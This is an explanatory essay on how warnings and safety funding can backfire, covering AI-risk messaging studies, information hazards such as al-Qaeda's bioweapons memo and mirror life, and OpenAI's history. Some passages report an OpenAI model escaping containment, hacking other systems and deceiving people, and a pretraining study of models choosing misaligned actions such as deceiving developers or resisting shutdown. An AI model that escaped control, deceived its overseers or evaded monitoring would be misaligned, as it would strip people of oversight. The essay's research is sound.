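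The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses. When they repeated the test in the larger third experiment, they found no drop. Participants in every group of that experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

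That is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten staff has to choose what they work on. A donor who makes extinction the main topic in a capital city could therefore crowd out other work without making voters less concerned about the problems it addresses.

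Warnings can also change minds in ways that campaigners may not want. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. That could be a problem for a donor whose main proposal is more testing. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions may explain part of the drop in confidence. They also found no clear change in whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

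People new to the subject seem easiest to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk and then took questions and counterarguments from Kestin. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and six lowered it. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%, but the average rose by only six points and most people didn't change their answer.

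Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than any other group's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is weak evidence about the public, because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. It is still a reason for care, because an hour was enough to make some newcomers more alarmed and more certain, and newcomers are the least able to tell if a speaker has overstated the case.

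### Which warnings work?

A warning can also fail to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

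Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death and their trouble imagining exponential growth, but they didn't test either explanation. They ranked messages against one another, so even the lowest-scoring theme could have persuaded some people, and nobody had to sign anything. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that catastrophe itself may not put people off. People can picture a bomb more easily than a machine takeover, which may explain the difference.

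*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, although a full nuclear war was just as unprecedented. Trippenbach and colleagues answer this obvious objection in a footnote, saying that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

AI may now have incidents that play a similar role. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked groups of conservatives and liberals to react to scripts about AI risk. The first-round script, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving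 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, many were horrified, and they stopped treating the catastrophic risks as far-fetched.

The researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, and Engagious gives no sample sizes, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits what happened with nuclear winter. Opponents have less to dispute in a documented event than in a forecast, as long as campaigners describe the event accurately and don't present it as proof of a broader claim.

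The groups were also more willing to back particular measures than regulation in general. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but were more open to requiring companies to report dangerous incidents or include a way to shut down AI systems in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for such measures may therefore not need to first persuade people about the risk of extinction. A clear request also gives people something to do other than despair, although Engagious measured support, not whether anyone acted. In focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

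Some donors worried about extinction may conclude that they should fund campaigns about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something close to this because they hope concern about everyday harms will create demand for policies against larger ones. This could work, but it may produce a jobs law that does nothing about catastrophe, and opponents who discover the donors' real motive can call the campaign dishonest. A campaign that names both concerns openly is safer, and Engagious found that its script worked when it began with present problems and then moved to future ones.

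How people receive a message also depends on who delivers it, though even a respected messenger can fail. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that handwashing by doctors saved patients' lives. According to 80,000 Hours, miscommunication and quarrels inside his hospital led colleagues to dismiss him as a crank and abandon the practice. In Lagos, the researchers invoked the authority of religious leaders in a highly religious country, but bribery went up.

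The safest course is to avoid suggesting that bad behaviour is usual, especially when it isn't. Cialdini and colleagues point out that fewer than 5% of visitors to the Petrified Forest took wood when they had the chance, so the park could truthfully have described thieves as a small minority. However, a sign that praised the majority worked no better than a polite request to leave the wood. Telling people how they compare with their peers seems to work better. Scientific American's *When Good Advice Goes Bad* describes letters telling 800 doctors that they prescribed more antibiotics per patient than most of their colleagues. The doctors then wrote 73,000 fewer prescriptions than they otherwise would have.

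Where bad behaviour is common, campaigners can't honestly claim otherwise. Cheeseman and Peiffer advise them to play down the scale of the problem, avoid billboards and newspapers, and aim their messages at people who haven't lost hope. A sponsored video with 1.6 million views is closer to a billboard than to a targeted message.

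## When does a warning help the wrong people?

An accurate, well-received campaign can still do harm, because people looking for a weapon may hear it too. Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Some information is dangerous because of its details. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea and so suggests to others that it is worth pursuing, even if they give no details and the idea has been in libraries for decades. Bostrom reasons that anyone who wants to do great harm has countless options and must work out which are worth the trouble. Experts who announce what frightens them most make that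 choice easier.

The difference matters to funders because the usual safeguard works only on details. A reviewer can cut a dangerous paragraph from a report and leave the argument intact, but the report will still draw attention to the threat, because that is the purpose of a warning. 80,000 Hours thinks newcomers are especially likely to misjudge what to make public. Someone who learns that a new technology could become a weapon may want to tell the public at once, so that voters press politicians to act. Sometimes that is right, but a newcomer often can't tell which information is sensitive.

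### The al-Qaeda memo

People who plan attacks rarely write down where they got the idea, so direct evidence of attention hazards is scarce. The best-documented case comes from a computer that al-Qaeda left behind in Kabul in 2001, which a *Wall Street Journal* reporter acquired late that year.

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told its military chief, Muhammad Atef, that he had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these extremely dangerous weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them", by worrying aloud again and again that they were simple to make from materials that were easy to get. The next month, the two men started a weapons programme, code-named Yogurt, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, according to an article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military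 academy at West Point.

The programme may have got further than its budget suggests, though al-Qaeda has never carried out a biological attack. OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Near Biological, Chemical Arms Production* summarises a March 2003 press report, based on documents and interrogations, that al-Qaeda was at least on the verge of producing weapons and might already have made some. The report deserves some caution because it relied on three unnamed people and appeared as the United States was invading Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

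The FBI eventually determined that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 (CTC Sentinel, 2026). The letters had looked like the work of foreign terrorists because they included the words "Death to America". Ivins didn't need a public warning to draw his attention to anthrax, so withholding such warnings doesn't protect against a trusted expert who turns to violence.

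Zawahiri's message is strong evidence that Western warnings reached and interested him, since he had no reason to flatter his enemies in private. It is weaker evidence that the warnings caused the programme, because Osama bin Laden already considered acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and al-Qaeda could have found the same books on its own. The warnings seem to have narrowed a search that was already under way.

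Zawahiri was interested in the claim that the weapons were easy to make. People who want the public to take a threat seriously have a reason to make that claim, because a weapon that only a superpower can build seems less urgent. But it is also the part of the warning most useful to a small group with little money, and most voters can support better hospitals and vaccines without believing that a beginner could start an epidemic. If the claim was exaggerated, it may have wasted al-Qaeda's time, though campaigners shouldn't count on that happening. An exaggerated claim would also fall outside Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information.

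### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 considered who else might hear the warning. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses only one form in its DNA and only one in its proteins. Mirror life would be an organism, probably a bacterium, made entirely of the reversed molecules.

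Nobody has made a mirror organism. The fear is that immune systems would largely fail against one, because they recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The idea was already public. Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop at the US National Academies cited a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and urged scientists to consider this before they started. *Wired* made a similar point in 2010. But nobody had studied the danger thoroughly, so the scientists mostly had to decide whether to draw attention to something already in print.

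Donors helped to fund and organise the deliberation. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a grant for a series of scientist-led discussions on the potential threat from mirror bacteria. Biosecurity staff at Coefficient Giving helped to convene the group, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Several members worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory. The institute says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that neither it nor the staff involved received funding for the research.

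James Smith, who coordinated the work, told 80,000 Hours that the working group began to form around mid-2024 and consulted privately for roughly six months. It included biologists who had hoped to create mirror life, as well as immunologists, ecologists and security specialists. The organisers asked them to look for flaws in the analysis. Most, including Smith, had been sceptical at first, but none could rule out a catastrophe. In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusion in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The J. Craig Venter Institute announced the publication in *Researchers call for global discussion* (2024).

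Smith's main reason for going public is that well-meaning scientists were already heading towards mirror life. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation funded a project to try to make mirror cells. A scientist at the workshop where the idea came up recalled that everyone thought it sounded cool, but no immunologists or ecologists were there. Smith argues that if the group had kept quiet, researchers would have continued developing the techniques until someone either made the organism or noticed the danger with less time to respond. Another member of the group, the immunologist Mark Davis, told Stanford University (2024) that people could prevent mirror life completely by thinking about it while it was still far off.

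The group delayed its warning but doesn't seem to have held back much of the substance. Adamala and colleagues don't mention withholding any findings, and their technical report covers both how feasible and how dangerous mirror life is. They relied more on lead time than on secrecy, since they judged that nobody could make mirror life for at least a decade. They also recommended that funders refuse to support attempts, that governments prevent anyone from making certain precursors, and that researchers study defences openly without building mirror bacteria.

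Institutions responded quickly. In February 2025, scientists met to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed limits on early genetic engineering. Nearly 100 people signed a statement from the meeting saying that nobody should create mirror life if the risks are as bad as they seem. The British government concluded that the creation of mirror life should be prevented, a German committee on biological safety endorsed the assessment of the risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes the next goal as an international consensus against making one key component of mirror life. The organisers of a September 2026 summit in Singapore hoped to build that consensus.

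That is harder to agree on than the original warning. Nearly everyone opposes making the organism, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Smith explains that some laboratories want the disputed component because it might help them make drugs, and nobody knows how many more steps it would take to get from the component to a living cell.

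The news has also spread well beyond the people who can act on it. Cara (2026) discussed it for the technology site Gizmodo in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, and Andreev (2026) covered it for the Russian state news agency in *Слишком опасно* ("Too dangerous"). *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about advanced AI, also mentions mirror bacteria.

### Should the scientists have kept quiet for longer?

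Much of the case against publishing comes from Smith's own account. He says everyone who had said they wanted to make mirror life joined the discussions and now opposes making it. If so, a private agreement among a few dozen people might have removed most of the near-term danger. The remaining danger would have come from malicious actors, whom Smith now names as his greatest concern, and publicity is more likely to inform them than to restrain them.

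The warning also had far more authority than anything printed before it. A reader could easily have missed a letter in 1992, but a warning from 38 leading scientists, some with Nobel prizes, that a risk is unprecedented is harder to miss. Smith has described mirror life as the worst biological threat he has seen, and that kind of ranking would help Bostrom's imagined attacker.

Regulation may make this worse. To ban particular components, governments must agree on which ones matter most, and a list of forbidden steps also shows people which steps to take. A warning about a general idea can therefore lead to the release of details.

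Smith argues for early limits on research because a government can always lift a pause, whereas nobody can take back knowledge. But nobody can take back a warning either, so the same argument favours waiting before publishing one.

Still, a private agreement would have been fragile. New students and laboratories abroad wouldn't have known about it, and a public funding agency can't easily reject proposals for reasons it won't give. Governments can ban a weapon before it exists, as many did in the 1970s with a treaty against manipulating the weather in war, but they have to name the weapon publicly to do so.

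Mirror life is also far beyond the means of most people who might want it. Smith cites estimates that creating it from today's science would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The lower figure is 125,000 times the most that al-Qaeda budgeted for its programme in 1999. A state could afford it but would gain little from a weapon likely to kill its own people. This protection may not last. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for RAND, puts the technology ten to 30 years away. Smith thinks advanced AI could bring it sooner, though he expects laboratory work to remain slow.

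The scientists were probably right to publish. The people closest to making mirror life meant well, and telling them why they should stop was the best way to stop them. Six more months of private talks with governments might have been better still, but the secret probably couldn't have lasted for years. This judgement is tentative because the benefits of publication are much easier to see than the harm. UNESCO's recommendation is public, whereas someone who got a dangerous idea from *Science* would keep it to himself. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and is looking for donors.

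### Warnings as training data

Warnings about AI may also influence the AI systems trained on them. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of internet text, including stories about murderous robots and the research papers and scenarios that AI safety donors pay for. These often describe misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner wrote about self-fulfilling misalignment, the possibility that models trained on such descriptions come to behave the same way. Fiction might have this effect as easily as fact, so the risk isn't strictly an information hazard.

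Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than commercial models have. Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the material about AI differed. One version used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the text. The other two used ordinary text plus millions of invented news articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems misbehaved in one version's invented documents, while in the other's they faced the same temptations and behaved well.

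The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios drawn from writing on AI safety, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
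|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about misaligned AI modestly raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action, by six percentage points in the scenarios the documents covered and not at all in the others. A model that answered at random would choose that action half the time. The version trained on ordinary text already chose it almost that often, and adding the documents raised the rate to about half.

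The filtered model is better evidence that writing about AI can do harm, since its rate fell in both sets of scenarios. But Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI, including fiction and general news, so a donor can't tell from the result how much of the effect comes from safety research.

After this first stage, companies train models further on examples of good answers and on people's or other models' preferences before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did similar further training, the model that had learned from documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. The harm sometimes lasted when they added the documents only near the end of the first stage, so timing seems to matter, but they can't fully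 explain why.

The benefit of good examples lasted more reliably. After the further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding such documents only in the last tenth of the first stage gave most of the benefit. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

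The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. A model that answers such questions correctly might still misbehave when given tools and a long task. The experiment also left out several kinds of further training that leading companies now use.

Tice and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples rather than trying to remove every bad one. Many of their documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns about the danger. They would filter out only especially harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched.

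So far, this is a weak reason for donors to stop funding public work on misaligned AI. Developers can add good examples or filter text themselves, and decades of science fiction would remain in the training data even if safety researchers stopped publishing. Stopping would also deprive people of research they need. A donor could reasonably pay for larger tests and ask grantees to be careful with details that would help a model evade its monitors.

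### Deciding whether to publish

Publicising a fact can be dangerous even if it is already in print. As Zawahiri's message shows, a fact can be public for decades before the people who would misuse it notice. The danger depends on whether they already know it and take it seriously. Another article about a weapon adds little if a hostile group has already tried to build it. But a press release could do real damage, even without technical details, when the only people who know the fact are specialists who have never thought of it as the basis for a weapon.

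A funder should then ask specifically who would act on the warning, because a lone attacker, a terrorist group and a government have different budgets and different reasons to hold back. A published warning stays available, so the answer can also change as technology gets cheaper.

Defenders also need to be able to act on the information. Biologists could drop their plans for mirror life and funders could stop paying for them, so both had to know. If no defence exists and there is nobody to dissuade, publicity gives attackers an idea and only worries everyone else. Even when defenders need a warning, they may not need every detail. A campaigner can usually explain why hospitals should prepare for an epidemic without ranking the worst pathogens or saying how cheaply someone could make them.

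80,000 Hours advises people who are in doubt to consider sharing their work privately with a specific group first. They can still publish it later, but they can't make it secret again once it is public. A small group may share the same blind spots, so it mattered that the mirror life group recruited immunologists and ecologists and asked them to prove it wrong. Any one member can also end the privacy by publishing against the judgement of the rest. A funder who pays for such a discussion should set a date for a decision before it starts, because well-meaning researchers unaware of the danger will keep working in the meantime.

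## Can money meant for safety speed up a dangerous technology?

Some people who take warnings about a dangerous technology seriously try to build it themselves, because they expect someone worse to build it otherwise. Donors can encourage this by funding the warnings or the laboratory. They can also speed up a technology by accident, when safety research they fund makes a product more useful or when scientists create a hazard to study it.

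### Building it before a rival does

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, and Albert Einstein signed it. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

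Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 its army gave up hope of having one in time for the war, but by the time the Allies were sure of this, the American project was far enough along to continue without the German threat. Szilard spent the summer of 1945 petitioning against using the bomb on Japanese cities. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger of a German bomb gave him some excuse.

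Fear of a German bomb was a reasonable excuse for Einstein's 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to support uranium research. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and nobody outside Germany could know how badly its programme would go. The letter may have mattered less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt's committee started with $6,000 and moved slowly, and the Americans began a crash programme only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

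In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a similar argument about AI to Elon Musk. He wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies.

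Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. To compete with it, OpenAI, the new charity, needed the same scarce researchers. Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told a co-founder, Greg Brockman, to offer recruits more.

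The founders had also heard an argument that their plan was dangerous. In January 2016, someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly wouldn't solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was hardly neutral, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, largely agreed with him. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment.

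Fear of Google had led the founders to start OpenAI as a charity, but by 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that July in which Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and suggested adding a for-profit company starting in 2018.

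They then fell out over who would control the company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares and absolute control. Musk testified that he at first wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but expected new shareholders to dilute his share, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, so the attempt to stop one company from dominating AI led to two more companies trying to build it.

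Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued it for betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that his donations had no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

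OpenAI probably brought some advances in AI forward. It had some of the field's best researchers, and one of the goals it pursued, set out in a July 2017 plan sent to Musk, was to have the best AI results every year. OpenAI's defenders can reply that advanced AI was coming anyway and that a company with no interest in safety might have taken OpenAI's place. That may be true, but OpenAI could still have made advanced AI come sooner.

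### A seat on the board

A donor can also try to make a leading developer safer from the inside. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

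Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the frontier would probably have far more influence over the outcome than a group that only studied the risks. A funder with a role inside such a laboratory could encourage alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) and make concern about AI risk more respectable among leading researchers. Open Philanthropy expected these benefits to matter more than anything OpenAI did with the money. It acknowledged that the chance of success was relatively small.

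Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder was right to publish this, but some of the experts best placed to argue against the grant worked for the organisation receiving it.

Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant doesn't discuss whether it might speed up AI, although it notes that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy may have considered this privately, since it says that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would have been too difficult. Critics raised other objections at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued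 that if the money wasn't significant to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project.

It's hard to say what the seat achieved. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what else he could legally share, and he noted that one director's influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky's vote was substantial, because he was one of only four directors OpenAI listed after Musk left. But OpenAI created its for-profit arm during his term, so the seat didn't keep the organisation a pure charity, and it's unclear whether he wanted it to.

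Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year. In November 2023, she and three other directors fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire him, lost their seats.

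OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last, because employees and investors could take the company's value elsewhere. In 2017, when OpenAI was a small charity funded by donations, a major donor could influence its decisions. OpenAI no longer needed that donor once it could raise billions from investors.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, before the failed firing. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also argued that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. That is a fair description of the gamble,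 but its weakness was that OpenAI could keep using whatever it had built with the money after the funder's influence had gone.

### Safety research that improves the product

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, a language model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. Researchers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

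Training models on human feedback, a method from alignment research, addresses a real safety problem, because people often can't write down exactly what they want from a machine but can recognise it when they see it. Customers have the same problem, so the method also makes models more useful to them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing text but often failed to follow instructions. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

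Two months later, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his decision to work on the technique. He argued that it wasn't very important commercially, because companies could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers and fixing the most obvious faults with cruder methods. But he also rejected the idea that all progress with human feedback counts as progress on alignment.

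One critic of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic said that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic's best guess was that this amounted to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Another commenter doubted that RLHF had depended on safety researchers at all, arguing that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway.

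Both sides seem to overstate their case. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, models trained on human feedback beat models that had only learned to imitate good answers, so imitation wasn't a perfect substitute. But OpenAI had been offering models trained on human feedback to software developers since January 2022, and the race did not begin until ten months later, when it put a similar model on a free website where anyone could chat with it. The product's design must therefore deserve some of the credit, or blame, that the critic gives to the technique. The $10 billion was a guess about a market that was only two months old.

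Companies now routinely use the technique to train chatbots. It makes models more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also teach them to give answers that merely sound right to the people judging them. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee and described his work on human feedback as foundational. The appointment shows that OpenAI respects his judgement, but not whether his research gave the world more or less time to prepare for dangerous AI.

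Donors can't avoid this problem by funding only alignment research, because an AI system that reliably does what people want is also a better product. They can favour work with less commercial value, such as testing whether a model deceives its overseers. Even that helps a company sell its models if customers trust them more afterwards.

### Creating a hazard in order to study it

In biology, research meant to protect people can itself create the danger. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had funded both projects.

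The scientists wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in birds. Critics replied that the experiments had created the kind of virus people feared, and that it could escape from a laboratory or others could use the research to make it. The viruses were less deadly than the headlines suggested, since ferrets that caught them through the air didn't die. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid with most of its genes from the much milder 2009 swine flu.

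A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods, but changed its mind after seeing revised papers. The journals published both in full in 2012. Defenders say the list of mutations has helped officials judge which outbreaks to worry about. Sceptics answer that the same mutation can behave differently in another strain, and that officials would prepare for a dangerous outbreak with or without the list.

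The two sides disagree enormously about the risk. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory accidents to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier factored in his own laboratory's precautions and calculated that a pandemic would start less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures may be too high for the best laboratories. But no laboratory can justify as much confidence as Fouchier's, because his figure is right only if his precautions fail independently and nobody makes a mistake he hasn't thought of.

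American policy has changed direction several times. In October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process, under which officials let both H5N1 laboratories resume work. The Biden administration issued broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, before federal agencies had much experience with those rules, President Trump ordered a halt to funding for this kind of dangerous research and told officials to replace the rules.

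NIH is a public agency, but a foundation that pays for protective research faces the same choice. It can often avoid the hazard by supporting work that doesn't require a more dangerous pathogen, such as vaccines that protect against many strains or better monitoring of farms. The mirror life scientists similarly proposed studying defences without building the bacteria.

### Where the trained people go

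A funder also can't control what the people it trains go on to do. Berger and Oehlsen say their fellowship programmes help people start careers at AI companies, nonprofits and government offices, so sending people to the companies is deliberate. A company can't make its systems safe without people who know how, and outsiders rarely have access to the newest models.

But a company can use the same skills to make its models more capable. Some people in the field complain that fellowships have become internship schemes for the leading laboratories. A safety researcher may later move to a capabilities team, or stay in a safety job and do work that mainly improves the product, as work on human feedback did. So even if funders knew where every fellow ended up, they would know little about whether the training had helped.

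Concern about safety can also make hiring cheaper for a company. OpenAI's founders planned to tell recruits that the pay was lower than other offers but that the goal was right. When DeepMind prepared its counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the team felt great because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A donor who persuades talented people that AI is the most important problem, and then vouches for one laboratory, gives that laboratory a recruiting advantage. This advantage mattered most when the laboratories were small. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017 and hoped to have 200 by January 2020.

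Anthropic is the largest example. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it in 2021, partly to give safety a higher priority. It is now a leading AI developer. Karnofsky joined it in 2025. A supporter would say that people who take the risks seriously now run a frontier company and can influence the others. A critic would reply that Altman made much the same argument about OpenAI in 2015. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether adding a careful competitor slows AI development or speeds it up.

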